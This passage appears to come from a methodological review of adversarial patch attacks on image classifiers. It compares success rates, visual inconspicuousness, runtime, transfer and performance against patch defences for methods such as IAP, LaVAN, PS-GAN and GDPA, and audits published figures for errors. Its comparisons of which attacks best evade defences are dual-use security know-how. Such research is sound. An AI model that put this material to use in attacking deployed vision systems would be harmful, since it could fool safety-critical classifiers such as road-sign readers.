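| Google patch | 97.9% | 0.77 | IAP |
| LaVAN | 100.0% | 0.78 | None |
| GDPA | 85.1% | 0.54 | IAP |
| Masked PGD | 70.5% | 0.20 | IAP |
| IAP | 99.4% | 0.07 | None |

Only LaVAN and IAP are undominated. LaVAN succeeds on six more images out of 1,000 than IAP, but its patches look nothing like the pixels they replace. The six-image lead is also weak evidence that LaVAN is more successful. If the two methods were equally successful, all six images on which they differ would favour the same method about 3% of the time, before correcting for the ten possible pairings of the five methods.

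IAP is also undominated on the other three victim models. The only other undominated attack is LaVAN on ResNet-50 and the Google patch on VGG16 and Swin Transformer Tiny. The success rates of these conspicuous attacks are so close to 100% that a difference of a few images determines which one is undominated.

A method that loses on success and appearance is still undominated if it is faster, but Dutta and Zhang give a time only for IAP, about 19 seconds per image. GDPA is probably faster, since Li and Ji's trained generator attacked 470 face images in 2.76 seconds, or about 0.006 seconds each. Masked PGD might be faster too, because it doesn't need IAP's search for a position. Until someone times all five methods on the same machine, the table supports a ranking only on success and appearance.

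#### One setting each for GDPA and masked PGD

Dutta and Zhang ran GDPA only at a visibility of 0.4 and masked PGD only with a limit of 16/255, so the table shows one point on each attack's trade-off between success and appearance. Other settings are unlikely to match IAP's 99.4% success at an LPIPS of 0.07. A looser limit should raise masked PGD's success rate above 70.5% but also push its LPIPS above 0.20, while a tighter limit should improve its appearance without raising its success. Likewise, changing GDPA's visibility should leave it with either an LPIPS of at least 0.54 or a success rate of at most 85.1%.

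Because each method is compared at a single setting, it is uncertain whether the two methods are really dominated. In Li and Ji's test on faces, with patches covering 5% or 10% of the image, GDPA came close to its highest success only at a visibility of about 0.6 or more. Their targeted attack on an ImageNet VGG19 reached 99.9% success with a patch covering 10% of the image. If a more visible GDPA patch did as well on Swin Base, it would beat IAP on success and probably look a little less conspicuous than LaVAN, so three methods would be undominated. The 70.5% for masked PGD is also untypical, since the same limit gave between 96.5% and 98.8% on the other three victim models.

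IAP's local LPIPS varies between experiments. It is 0.07 in the main result, but it never fell below 0.108 in the test of the penalty weight, which used the same victim model. The two experiments probably used different settings. Even 0.108 is well below masked PGD's 0.20, so IAP ranks ahead of masked PGD on this metric with either figure.

#### A patch area of 14%

The patch area matters more. Dutta and Zhang repeated the attack on Swin Base with smaller patches:

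| Patch area | Targeted success | Local LPIPS | Local SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.413 | 0.640 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.308 | 0.784 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.24 (printed as 0.024) | 0.854 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.183 | 0.896 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.152 | 0.920 |
| 12% | 99.0% | 0.126 | 0.934 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.070 | 0.970 |

The printed value of 0.024 doesn't fit the rows around it or the SSIM column, so it is almost certainly a misprint for 0.24.

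For IAP, success and appearance both improve as the patch grows, because the attack can spread its changes more thinly. Patch area is therefore a poor way to trade one against the other. If patch area varied between methods, the comparison would favour the largest patches, because local scores don't account for size. It's better to fix the area and draw a separate curve for each size.

IAP might lose its advantage over masked PGD with a 2% patch. Masked PGD limits the change to each pixel whatever the size of the patch, so its local LPIPS would probably stay near 0.20 while its success fell, compared with an LPIPS of 0.413 for IAP at that size. Masked PGD would then be better on appearance, but IAP would probably succeed more often.

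The conspicuous methods may also have a larger lead in success when patches are small. Li and Ji report success rates of 93.8% for LaVAN and 94.4% for GDPA with 2% patches, but they attacked VGG19, which may be easier to fool. Dutta and Zhang say that IAP succeeds at least as often as its rivals at every patch size they tried. The two papers are compatible only if the difference comes from the victim models or the attack settings.

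### Summary scores

When neither of two methods dominates the other, a single figure can still settle a practical question, provided the tester fixes its terms beforehand.

**Success at a fixed appearance limit** suits someone who needs patches that people won't notice. At a local LPIPS limit of 0.25, only masked PGD (70.5% success) and IAP (99.4%) qualify on Swin Base.

**Appearance at a fixed success rate** suits someone who needs the attack to work. If the minimum is 95%, the candidates are the Google patch (0.77), LaVAN (0.78) and IAP (0.07). Masked PGD misses the minimum, though it might have met it with a slightly looser limit. This is another reason to have curves, because a tester can use them to read each method's appearance at exactly 95%.

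**Cost to reach both** is usually the most useful figure for testing a classifier. IAP meets the same two thresholds on all four of Dutta and Zhang's victim models, and masked PGD meets them on ResNet-50 (97.8%, 0.24) and Swin Tiny (98.8%, 0.19). If masked PGD is much faster, it is the better choice for those two models, but a tester would need the missing times to know.

#### How weights reverse an order

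A weighted score combines everything into one number, such as

`score = w × success + (1 - w) × (1 - LPIPS)`

where `w` is the weight on success. The table applies this formula to the Swin Base results in three ways:

| Method | Equal weights, local LPIPS | 80% on success, local LPIPS | Equal weights, global LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google patch | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| LaVAN | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
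| GDPA | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Masked PGD | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| IAP | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With equal weights and local LPIPS, masked PGD ranks second. Raising the weight on success from 50% to 80% moves it to last and LaVAN to second. Keeping equal weights but measuring LPIPS over the whole image has the same effect, because whole-image scores barely differ between patches. An author could therefore reverse the ranking of the four older methods without changing any measurements.

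IAP stays first throughout. LaVAN would overtake it on the local score only if success had more than 99% of the weight. No choice of positive weights can put a method above one that dominates it on the same measures, so it makes sense to remove dominated methods before weighing the rest.

Multiplying measures has similar problems. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports success, patch area and queries separately, along with a joint cost, which is the median number of queries multiplied by the median share of the image covered. An attack with 1,000 queries and a 2% patch has the same joint cost, 20, as one with 200 queries and a 10% patch, though the two would suit very different situations. The joint cost also leaves out success, so readers still need the separate columns.

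### Benchmarks with equal budgets

AttackBench, the comparison of whole-image attacks by Cinà and colleagues, summarises an entire curve. Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark records the smallest change with which the attack fools the victim, then plots the victim's accuracy against the size of change allowed. It also builds a composite "best attack" by taking the smallest change that any attack found for each image. The score is

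`optimality = area above the attack's curve / area above the best attack's curve`

with both areas measured up to the size of change at which the best attack fools the victim on every image. A score of 100% means that the attack always found the smallest change known. The score is relative, so adding a stronger attack to the benchmark can lower everyone else's.

The attack with the highest score isn't always the best choice once running time is considered. In one group of ImageNet tests, an attack called APGD scored 98.0% in 1,086 seconds, while another called PDPGD scored 97.3% in 339 seconds. Scores can also vary between implementations of the same attack. In another group of tests, one software library's version of APGD scored 95.9%, while the original code scored only 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions used different loss functions.

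The same score could work for patches, with local LPIPS in place of the size of the change and a separate curve for each patch area. The tester would need to find the lowest LPIPS at which each method fools the victim on each image. A universal patch or a generator can't adjust to one image this way, so the tester would have to build its curve from the settings in its sweep.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, found that comparing attacks across a range of perturbation limits can reverse the result from a single limit. They studied whole-image attacks that transfer from one classifier to others. At the usual limit of 16/255, the attacks that succeeded more often also looked worse. But when they ran each attack at limits from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared the attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks looked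 better on almost every appearance measure, because a stronger attack can reach the same success rate with a smaller limit.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tightening the limit on how far a patch may differ from a reference picture can only reduce the best possible success rate or leave it unchanged. Let `S(d)` be the highest success rate that any patch can reach while its distance from the reference picture is at most `d`. Every patch that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so `S(d)` can't fall as `d` grows.

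Several research groups go further and treat the loss as substantial. Yan and colleagues say that requiring a natural appearance inherently restricts the search and weakens the attack. Ji and colleagues say the loss occurs on road signs because effective patches tend to cover the digits and symbols, where drivers look. Kazoom and colleagues also find lower success among the realistic methods they compare, although they present their own as an exception.

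The experimental support comes mostly from sweeps like PS-GAN's. *PhysPatch* (2025), which attacks multimodal language models used for driving, tried patches of 90, 120 and 150 pixels a side and limits from 4 to 64. Larger patches and looser limits increased success but worsened image quality. But each sweep varies only one method's settings, so it can't show that a better method would face the same trade-off.

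Much of the apparent trade-off may instead come from poor placement and optimisation. In Li and Ji's targeted attacks on ImageNet, learning where to place the patch raised success from 79.3% to 89.3% at a patch area of 1%. At 10%, where nearly every patch worked, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points. Dutta and Zhang replaced IAP's colour-preserving update with the standard Adam optimiser. Success rose from 99.4% to 100%, but local LPIPS rose from 0.07 to 0.662. IAP's update therefore fails on six more images in 1,000 but makes the patch far harder to see.

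Yan and colleagues' tests also suggest that the quality of the search matters. They fixed the text request given to the image generator and measured a detector's average precision at finding people, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The score was 24.24% when the request was for a dog and 60.11% when it was for a sunflower field. All the requests described ordinary pictures, so the choice of subject made a large difference. Their full method, which changes the subject during the search, beat most of the earlier attacks in their main comparison. Those attacks also used natural-looking patches, so the result doesn't show that natural patches can match unrestricted ones.

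Dai and colleagues call the conflict between success and appearance an artefact of testing at one limit. Their evidence supports this for comparisons between attacks. Within a single attack, a looser limit still tends to raise success and worsen appearance, a trade-off that better methods improve but don't remove.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much success falls as patches are made harder to see, in the range that matters. On ImageNet photographs, it seems to fall very little when patches can cover 14% of the image, since almost invisible ones succeed 99.4% of the time. With only 2%, IAP loses 27 points of success and its patches become easier to see. On GTSRB, PS-GAN's sweep suggests a moderate loss, because the classifier was 11 points more accurate under the tight limit than under the loose one. PS-GAN is an old method, and one with better placement might lose less, but IAP's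 ImageNet result may not carry over to the flat colours of road signs.

### Showing GTSRB and ImageNet side by side

The two datasets need separate charts with the same axes, symbols and patch areas. Each chart should show the grey-square control's success rate as a horizontal line. People should also check any appearance limit separately on each dataset, since an LPIPS of 0.2 may not be equally visible on a blurred sign and a sharp photograph.

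Averaging results across the datasets hides important differences between them. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the average accuracy under attack is 3.1% for PS-GAN with the loose limit and 3.9% for LaVAN. PS-GAN's lead comes entirely from GTSRB, and the two methods tie on ImageNet. An average also depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Counting each dataset equally gives a different result from counting each image equally, particularly in a test with 430 signs and 1,000 photographs.

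A results table can put the datasets in neighbouring columns and list success at the chosen appearance limit, appearance at the chosen success rate, and the cost of reaching both. If a method never reaches a threshold, the entry should give "not reached" and the highest success rate the method achieved, because readers may take a blank cell to mean that nobody ran the test.

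## Two published comparisons, checked figure by figure

Two studies have tested patch attacks on both GTSRB and ImageNet. Liu and colleagues introduced PS-GAN in 2019 and compared it with the Google patch and LaVAN on each dataset. Kazoom and colleagues released their generator as a preprint in 2025 and published it at a workshop in March 2026. They compared eight methods in one table, apparently on ImageNet, but tested only their own method on GTSRB. No later study seems to cover both datasets, so the PS-GAN paper is still the only one that directly compares several methods on both.

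### PS-GAN's images and victims

Liu and colleagues used 20 of GTSRB's 43 classes and took seed patches from 20 categories of QuickDraw, a public collection of 50 million quick drawings. They took pictures of monkeys, dogs, cats and dining tables from ImageNet, with apples, oranges and baseballs as seed patches. They scaled every image to 128 by 128 pixels and every patch to 16 by 16, so a patch covered 1.6% of the image on both datasets.

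Much of this design is sound. The patch area and the measure of success are the same on both datasets, and all three attacks were trained for 200 epochs. Liu and colleagues compared the older attacks with both the tightly and the loosely constrained versions of PS-GAN. They also measured the classifier's accuracy with unaltered seed patches, a control that many patch studies leave out.

However, the researchers chose ImageNet pictures and seeds that go well together, such as a dining table and an apple. PS-GAN's patches therefore probably looked better in this test than they would on randomly chosen photographs.

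It's also unclear how many labels the ImageNet classifier had. If it had all 1,000, confusing two dog breeds may have counted as a successful attack. If Liu and colleagues merged the classes into four, random guessing would give 25% accuracy, which is exactly what they report under PS-GAN's tight limit.

Their descriptions of the network attacked on ImageNet also conflict. A table caption lists VY, a traffic-sign network, for both datasets, but the text gives VY for GTSRB and VGG16 for ImageNet. PS-GAN's scores are the same in both places, so they probably come from one experiment. VGG16 is the more plausible network for photographs of animals.

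VY is a rather weak classifier. Its clean accuracy was 89.5% on 20 classes, whereas the eight networks that Pavlitska and colleagues trained in 2024 all reached at least 96% on the full set of 43. An attack that works well on VY might work less well on a better sign classifier.

### A lead of one image

Each of the eight main results matches a whole number of images out of 64, though the 1.5% fits only if rounded down, because one image in 64 is 1.56%. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack (lower means a stronger attack), the matching number of images and the 95% Wilson interval for a sample of 64.

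| Attack | GTSRB | Interval | ImageNet | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-GAN, tight limit | 12.5% (8 images) | 6.5–22.8% | 25.0% (16 images) | 16.0–36.8% |
| PS-GAN, loose limit | 1.5% (1 image) | 0.3–8.3% | 4.7% (3 images) | 1.6–12.9% |
| Google patch | 4.7% (3 images) | 1.6–12.9% | 6.3% (4 images) | 2.5–15.0% |
| LaVAN | 3.1% (2 images) | 0.9–10.7% | 4.7% (3 images) | 1.6–12.9% |

The sample size of 64, which was also the training batch size, is an inference. For a separate test of how well patches transfer between classifiers, Liu and colleagues say they used 640 random inputs, but 47 of the 49 accuracies match multiples of 1/64. If each accuracy came from 640 results, only about one in ten would match by chance, so they may have reported one batch out of ten. The accuracies on clean images and with seed patches don't match multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from a larger sample.

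If the main test used 64 images, the loosely constrained PS-GAN beat LaVAN by one image on GTSRB and tied with it on ImageNet. With 640 images, the GTSRB lead would be ten images. If the two rates are treated as separate samples, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. A paired test might give a clearer answer, but it requires the result for each image.

The choice of epoch adds to the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues observed that the success of the Google patch and LaVAN kept fluctuating sharply during training, while PS-GAN's settled. They attribute the fluctuation to patches that work on the training images but generalise poorly. Because of the fluctuation, a comparison after 200 epochs measures the older attacks at an arbitrary point, and a lead of one or two images could have disappeared an epoch earlier.

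With 64 images, the clearest difference is on ImageNet, where PS-GAN with the tight limit was weaker than the older attacks. The classifier still labelled 16 images correctly under PS-GAN, compared with four under the Google patch and three under LaVAN. An exact paired test gives a p-value of at most about 1.2% for each comparison, regardless of how much the sets of correctly labelled images overlap. The corresponding differences on GTSRB are too small to rule out chance.

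The two older attacks, the Google patch and LaVAN, may also have had two disadvantages. Liu and colleagues note that some of the older attacks' patches landed outside the sign, whereas PS-GAN used Grad-CAM to choose a position. Both older attacks were also originally designed to produce a particular label, which is harder than causing any error. Unless Liu and colleagues changed those attacks' objectives, the test favoured PS-GAN. Even so, both attacks came within two images of PS-GAN's stronger version.

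### What the harmless patch did

The seed-patch control shows that the ImageNet classifier was much more sensitive to an ordinary sticker:

| | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy with seed patches | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy with PS-GAN, tight limit | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Points lost to the seed patch | 3.9 | 20.0 |
| Further points lost to PS-GAN's changes | 73.1 | 42.6 |

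The harmless patch accounts for 20 of the 62.6 accuracy points lost on ImageNet, or about a third, but only 5% of the loss on GTSRB. Comparing only the clean and attacked accuracies would therefore overstate PS-GAN's effect on ImageNet.

The adversarial changes fooled the victim model on an estimated 85% or so of the GTSRB images and 63% of the ImageNet images that it could still classify correctly with the seed patch. These rough estimates are calculated from the table and assume that PS-GAN's changes never corrected an error caused by the seed.

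One possible reason that a small picture of fruit lowers accuracy by 20 points is that ImageNet has labels for baseballs, oranges and Granny Smith apples. If all 1,000 labels were available, the victim model may sometimes have output the label for the object on the patch, which isn't entirely wrong. GTSRB, by contrast, has no label for a scrawl. Placement may also have contributed if the seeds covered an animal's face.

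Liu and colleagues tested this control only for PS-GAN. The Google patch and LaVAN cover the same share of the image, but not always the same part, so the seed results don't show how much of their success came from hiding what was underneath.

### One version for success, another for appearance

Liu and colleagues set out to compare attack success, visual fidelity and time, but they show fidelity only in pictures. The main set of pictures shows only successful attacks, so readers can't judge how the typical patch looked.

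The paper's claim that PS-GAN outperforms the older attacks relies on results from two different versions of PS-GAN. The evidence that its patches look natural comes from the version with the tight limit, while the small lead in success comes from the version with the loose limit.

A natural-looking attack can still be useful if it is somewhat weaker. On GTSRB, the tight version reduced accuracy to 12.5%, and its patches seem to resemble ordinary scrawls. To show that this is a better trade-off than the older methods, Liu and colleagues would have needed to test the Google patch with its optional distortion limit as well.

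### A patch in a tenth of a second

Per patch, PS-GAN was several hundred times as fast as the alternatives:

| Attack | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Google patch | 61.2 s | 72.3 s |
| LaVAN | 65.4 s | 81.5 s |
| PS-GAN | 0.106 s | 0.111 s |

The PS-GAN times apparently leave out training, which took 250 epochs on a cluster of Tesla K80 processors. The time for the older Google patch includes training, because the search that makes the patch is the training.

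Liu and colleagues don't give a training time for PS-GAN. If training took ten hours, PS-GAN would take less total time than the Google patch only after about 589 patches on GTSRB, or 499 on ImageNet. Each extra hour would raise the GTSRB figure by about 59 patches.

This comparison still favors PS-GAN, because it assumes that the attacker needs a new Google patch every time. Brown and colleagues designed their patch to work in any scene, so one may be enough for a whole test set. In that case, even if training took no time, generating a separate PS-GAN patch for each image would take longer than making one Google patch after about 577 images on GTSRB or 651 on ImageNet.

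If PS-GAN's generator doesn't use the image, as its equations imply, the attacker might reuse its patches as well. The comparison would then depend on training time, and PS-GAN would have to train in about a minute to beat a single 61-second Google patch.

The LaVAN figures are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't say which version they timed. The break-even calculation suits the single-image version but not the universal one, whose 65 seconds can be spread over the whole test set.

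### Eight methods in one table

Kazoom and colleagues tested a wider range of classifiers than Liu and colleagues did, including several vision transformers. They report clean accuracy beside their results and compare three ways of placing the patch. They also publish results unfavorable to their method, such as the low success rates for randomly placed patches on GTSRB.

The abstract claims that success and target success consistently exceed 99% across all settings, but none of the 18 GTSRB results reaches 99%. The highest is 98.51%. The abstract of the 2026 workshop version repeats the claim.

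Their comparison of methods uses patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The labels in this table are theirs, and G-Patch is an attack designed for vision transformers:

| Method | Access | Realistic | Goal | Success rate | Target success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google patch | White-box | No | Targeted | 20.91% | 11.31% |
| LaVAN | White-box | No | Targeted | 80.13% | 77.51% |
| PatchAttack | Black-box | No | Targeted | 98.13% | 97.60% |
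| TnT | White-box | Yes | Targeted | 94.71% | 94.61% |
| VRAP | White-box | No | Untargeted | 94.35% | – |
| PS-GAN | Black-box | No | Targeted | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| G-Patch | Black-box | Yes | Targeted | 94.61% | 94.57% |
| Generator of Kazoom and colleagues | Black-box | Yes | Targeted | 99.83% | 99.98% |

Kazoom and colleagues label both their method and G-Patch as having targeted control, realism and black-box access, which contradicts their claim that only their approach combines all three. Their method does have a higher success rate than G-Patch.

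#### Neither set of definitions fits

The two percentage columns are difficult to interpret because the appendix and the main text define success and target success differently. In the appendix, any wrong label counts as a success, and target success means the attacked image gets the target label. The main text requires the target label for a success and measures target success on the patch alone.

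The last row of the comparison conflicts with the appendix. An image that gets the target label is also mislabeled, unless the target is its true class. Target success can therefore exceed the success rate by at most the share of test images in the target class. That share is 0.1% on ImageNet's validation set, but the gap between 99.98% and 99.83% is 0.15 percentage points. The 2.66% success rate mentioned earlier also conflicts with the appendix.

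The main text's definition of target success applies a separate classifier to the patch alone, so the patch's position on the image shouldn't matter. But for 64 by 64 patches on a GTSRB ViT-B/16, target success was 90.31% at the Grad-CAM peak, 24.67% at the centre and 2.04% at random positions. These look like results for whole images, which is how the appendix describes the measure.

A copying error could explain the last row. Its success rate of 99.83% matches Swin-B/16 with Grad-CAM placement, where target success was also 99.83%. Its other figure, 99.98%, matches target success on ViT-B/16, so the row may combine results from two classifiers. If so, the excess of 0.15 points does not matter in itself, but it is unclear which classifier the other seven methods attacked, as the caption names neither a classifier nor a dataset.

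#### PS-GAN under different labels

The PS-GAN row does not match the attack that Liu and colleagues published. Their attack is untargeted and, in the main tests, semi-white-box, though they tested black-box transfer separately.

Kazoom and colleagues list a 95.0% targeted success rate for PS-GAN, which is an untargeted attack. They may have built a targeted version, or they may have entered the same figure in both the targeted and untargeted columns. Both PS-GAN percentages have one decimal place while all the others have two, so they might come from a different source.

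There is more support for calling PS-GAN unrealistic. Wang and Wang judged its patches less realistic than real scrawls, and Dutta and Zhang count it among the conspicuous attacks when run at its strongest settings. The label may therefore be fair for the loose version but not the tight one, a difference that a table with one row per method can't show.

### A partial correction

As noted earlier, two tables in the preprint give conflicting figures for the same ImageNet ViT-B/16. The supplement to the workshop version, also by Kazoom and colleagues, changes some of these figures. The table below gives the success rates for 64 by 64 patches. The last column is for a generator trained only to fool the classifier, without the two terms that keep the patch close to its seed.

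| Position | Preprint, main results | Preprint, test of loss terms | 2026 supplement, test of loss terms | Without the appearance terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 79.89% | 99.89% | 79.89% | 75.62% |
| Random | 87.91% | 97.91% | 57.91% | 74.35% |
| Grad-CAM peak | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 73.84% |

The centre result now matches the preprint's main results. The new random result, 57.91%, matches neither earlier figure. It equals the preprint's *target success* at random positions, so it may have been copied by mistake from the neighbouring column.

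The revised figures undermine a conclusion that the supplement still draws. Kazoom and colleagues write that the full objective achieves 99.89% to 99.99% across placements and that all the loss terms are necessary. In their revised figures, adding the appearance terms raises success by about four points at the centre but lowers it by 16 at random positions. Target success falls at both, from 72.48% to 53.88% at the centre and from 70.19% to 47.91% at random positions. The large benefit remains only at the Grad-CAM peak.

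#### Target labels without a target

In the same test, Kazoom and colleagues accidentally included a control by also training the generator with only the two appearance terms. This trained it to reproduce the seed patch, but not to cause misclassification. The resulting patches still produced the target label for 22.36% to 29.08% of the images, depending on placement.

That training doesn't use the target, so an ordinary seed should rarely produce it. The seed may have looked like the target, in which case part of the full method's success comes from pasting in a picture of the target object. Otherwise, the figures are probably wrong. Testing the unaltered seed would help distinguish these explanations, but neither version of the appendix includes such a test.

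#### Whose gradients?

The supplement also gives a mathematical argument that training is stable. The argument uses the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the attacked image, which suggests that training uses some classifier's gradients. It doesn't show whether that classifier is the victim, so it remains unclear whether the "black-box" label is accurate.

### Why the Google patch scores 21% or 98%

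The Google patch is the oldest method in all these comparisons and the least consistent. The table converts the accuracies of Liu and colleagues into error rates so that higher figures always mean stronger attacks:

| Study and dataset | Patch area | What counts as success | Google patch | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GTSRB | 1.6% | Any wrong label | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, ImageNet | 1.6% | Any wrong label | 93.7% | 95.3% |
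| Kazoom and colleagues, apparently ImageNet | 8.2% | Unclear | 20.91% | 80.13% |
| Dutta and Zhang, ImageNet | 14.1% | The label "toaster" | 97.9–100% | 93.6–100% |

Patch area explains some of the difference. Dutta and Zhang's patches had 1.7 times as many pixels as Kazoom and colleagues', and larger patches are stronger. But even the smallest patches in the table caused errors on more than 90% of the images. That test was easier than a targeted one because it accepted any wrong label, but targeted evidence also suggests that area doesn't explain the whole difference. According to Karmon and colleagues, the original Google patches worked in about 90% of tested conditions at an area of about 10%, so a drop to 21% at 8.2% would be surprisingly steep.

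The choice of images is an unlikely cause. Dutta and Zhang counted only images that the victim model classified correctly beforehand, but including misclassified images would normally raise an untargeted success rate. If Kazoom and colleagues followed their appendix and the victim was Swin-B/16, its ordinary mistakes would account for 16.7 of the 20.91 points. The Google patch would then have added only about 4.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a patch that covered 8.2% of the image and an attack that had full access to the victim.

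Differences in how the researchers ran the attack are more plausible:

- A single patch for all images has a harder task than a new patch for each one. Either later study may have used a narrower version than the original.
- Given how much placement affected Kazoom and colleagues' own patches, a Google patch placed at random would have been at a serious disadvantage.
- Some targets are easier than others. Dutta and Zhang used "toaster", the label that the original Google patch made famous.
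- A universal patch needs a long search. With too few steps or a poor step size, it may never become effective.

The victim models probably matter less, because both studies include a ResNet-50 and a base-sized Swin Transformer. It's impossible to be certain without the missing settings, but 20.91% looks more like the result of a badly configured baseline than of a weak method.

An experiment with one classifier and one target label could largely settle this. It would test all eight combinations of patch area (8.2% or 14.1%), patch type (one for all images or one for each), and position (fixed or random). If the score fell to around 21% in one of them, the difference in setup would explain the conflict.

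LaVAN's 80.13% is more plausible. Karmon and colleagues reported 74.1% for their universal version with a patch covering 2% of the image, so about 80% with a patch covering 8.2% is low but believable if Kazoom and colleagues used that version.

Kazoom and colleagues' table gives VRAP a success rate of 94.35%, which also roughly agrees with VRAP's own paper. Wang and Wang report more than 90% on four ImageNet classifiers, with patches that seem to be about 67 pixels wide. Their definition of success also needs correcting. It counts the images that the classifier gets right with the harmless original patch and wrong with the adversarial one, then divides by all the test images. VGG16 classified only 90.4% of those images correctly before the attack, so the success rate on VGG16 could hardly reach the 100% they report. They probably divided by only the images classified correctly with the original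 patch.

### A checklist for readers

1. Multiply each percentage by the number of test images. The result should be close to a whole number, and the difference between two methods may turn out to be a single image.
2. Compare the untargeted success rate with the victim's error rate on clean images. If the success rate is lower, the researchers probably excluded some images or required a particular label.
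3. Check that target success doesn't exceed the rate for any wrong label.
4. Look for the same experiment elsewhere in the paper, in the appendix and in later versions, and compare the figures.
5. Look up each older method in its original paper. If it did much better there, compare the patch area, position, target and number of steps before concluding that the method is weak.
6. Look for a result with a harmless patch of the same size. In tests by D'Urso and colleagues, plain squares sometimes affected a sign detector as much as optimised patches did.
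7. Make sure that the setting with the best success rate is also the one whose appearance the researchers measured.
8. Find out whether the time per patch includes training, and how many images one patch can serve.
9. Compare the claim in the abstract with the weakest result in the tables.

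## Whether a ranking holds for other models, defences and printed patches

Most of the rankings so far come from digital patches tested on an undefended classifier, usually the same network the patches were made for. The attacks can rank differently when the attacker has no access to the target network, when the network's owner has installed a defence, or when the patch has to work on paper in front of a camera.

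### Other models

In a transfer test, researchers try a patch on networks they didn't use to make it. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) that such tests lack a standard framework, which can bias comparisons between attacks. Patch studies have a more basic gap, because Liu and colleagues tested only PS-GAN for transfer and Dutta and Zhang tested only IAP. Neither study therefore shows whether its ranking would hold on another network.

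The PS-GAN results show how much the victim model matters. Liu and colleagues made patches on seven GTSRB classifiers and tried each set on all seven. VY's own patches were the least effective against it, leaving it with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 1.6% to 9.4% for patches from the other six networks. Patches made on a ResNet left that ResNet with 34.4% accuracy and VY with 3.1%. VY seems easy to fool, so good transfer to VY is weak evidence that an attack transfers well in general.

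#### The ImageNet-Patch benchmark

*ImageNet-Patch* keeps the attack fixed and compares models. It uses the Google patch method to make ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels (5.0% of the image) against three older networks at once. Each patch goes onto the same 5,000 images at random positions and angles, which gives 50,000 attacked images. Anyone can then test a classifier without making a patch. The benchmark's own tests cover 127 models and give detailed results for 15, including these:

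| Networks | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make the patches (AlexNet, ResNet18, SqueezeNet) | 56.2–69.7% | 9.4–28.9% | 25.6–61.0% |
| Other ordinary networks (GoogLeNet, MobileNet, Inception v3) | 69.6–73.7% | 41.2–54.1% | 1.7–10.6% |
| Trained to resist attacks (three ResNet-50s) | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Trained on much more data (three networks) | 73.5–83.8% | 50.7–77.4% | 0.8–10.4% |

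Targeted success falls much more than untargeted success when the patches are tested on a new network. A ranking of attacks by targeted success on the network they were designed to fool could therefore be quite different on another network.

Low success with transferred patches doesn't show that a network is safe. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tried the same ten patches on a Swin Transformer Tiny and got the target label on only 0.67% of images. Dutta and Zhang ran the Google patch method directly on a Swin Transformer Tiny and succeeded on 99.8%. Their patches were almost three times as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gap. *ImageNet-Patch* describes its results as an approximate first assessment and recommends attacking the model itself for a more accurate one.

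A tester could use the same procedure to rank attacks. They would make ten patches with each method on the same three source networks, apply all the patches to the same images, and test those images on the same unseen victim models.

#### Patches on noisy images

Kumar and Agarwal also added noise of the kind that cameras produce. Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, usually lowered accuracy the most:

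| Network | Accuracy without patch | With patch | With patch and impulse noise | Target label, patch only | Target label, patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64.62% | 8.38% | 1.39% | 26.26% | 37.91% |
| VGG-16 | 78.30% | 46.45% | 2.72% | 11.74% | 38.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% | 12.49% | 7.04% | 30.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10% | 82.68% | 62.84% | 0.71% | 5.70% |

They give no accuracy for noise without a patch, so it's unclear how much of the ResNet-50's further drop of 48 points comes from the noise alone. The targeted results are more informative, because noise by itself should very rarely produce one particular label. The rise from 7% to 30% suggests that noise weakens the evidence for the true label and gives the patch more influence. Noise also changed the order of the models. AlexNet gave the target label more than twice as often as VGG-16 on clear images,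 but slightly less often on noisy ones.

### Defences

Dutta and Zhang made patches on an undefended ResNet-50 and then ran the attacked images through six defences, which try to find a patch and remove it or repair the image. The table gives targeted success rates:

| Attack | No defence | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | DW | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google patch | 99.1% | 46.8% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
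| LaVAN | 100.0% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 54.0% | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| GDPA | 93.7% | 67.1% | 94.0% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 57.0% | 52.1% |
| Masked PGD | 97.8% | 68.2% | 95.1% | 11.6% | 79.0% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| IAP | 99.5% | 78.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

LaVAN ranks first without a defence but fourth under five of the six defences. Its success rate ranges from 0.3% under Jujutsu to 54.0% under DW, although both defences look for regions that strongly influence the classifier. The order of the attacks varies much less between defences. From most to least successful, it is IAP, masked PGD, GDPA, LaVAN and the Google patch under every defence except DW, where GDPA falls from third to last.

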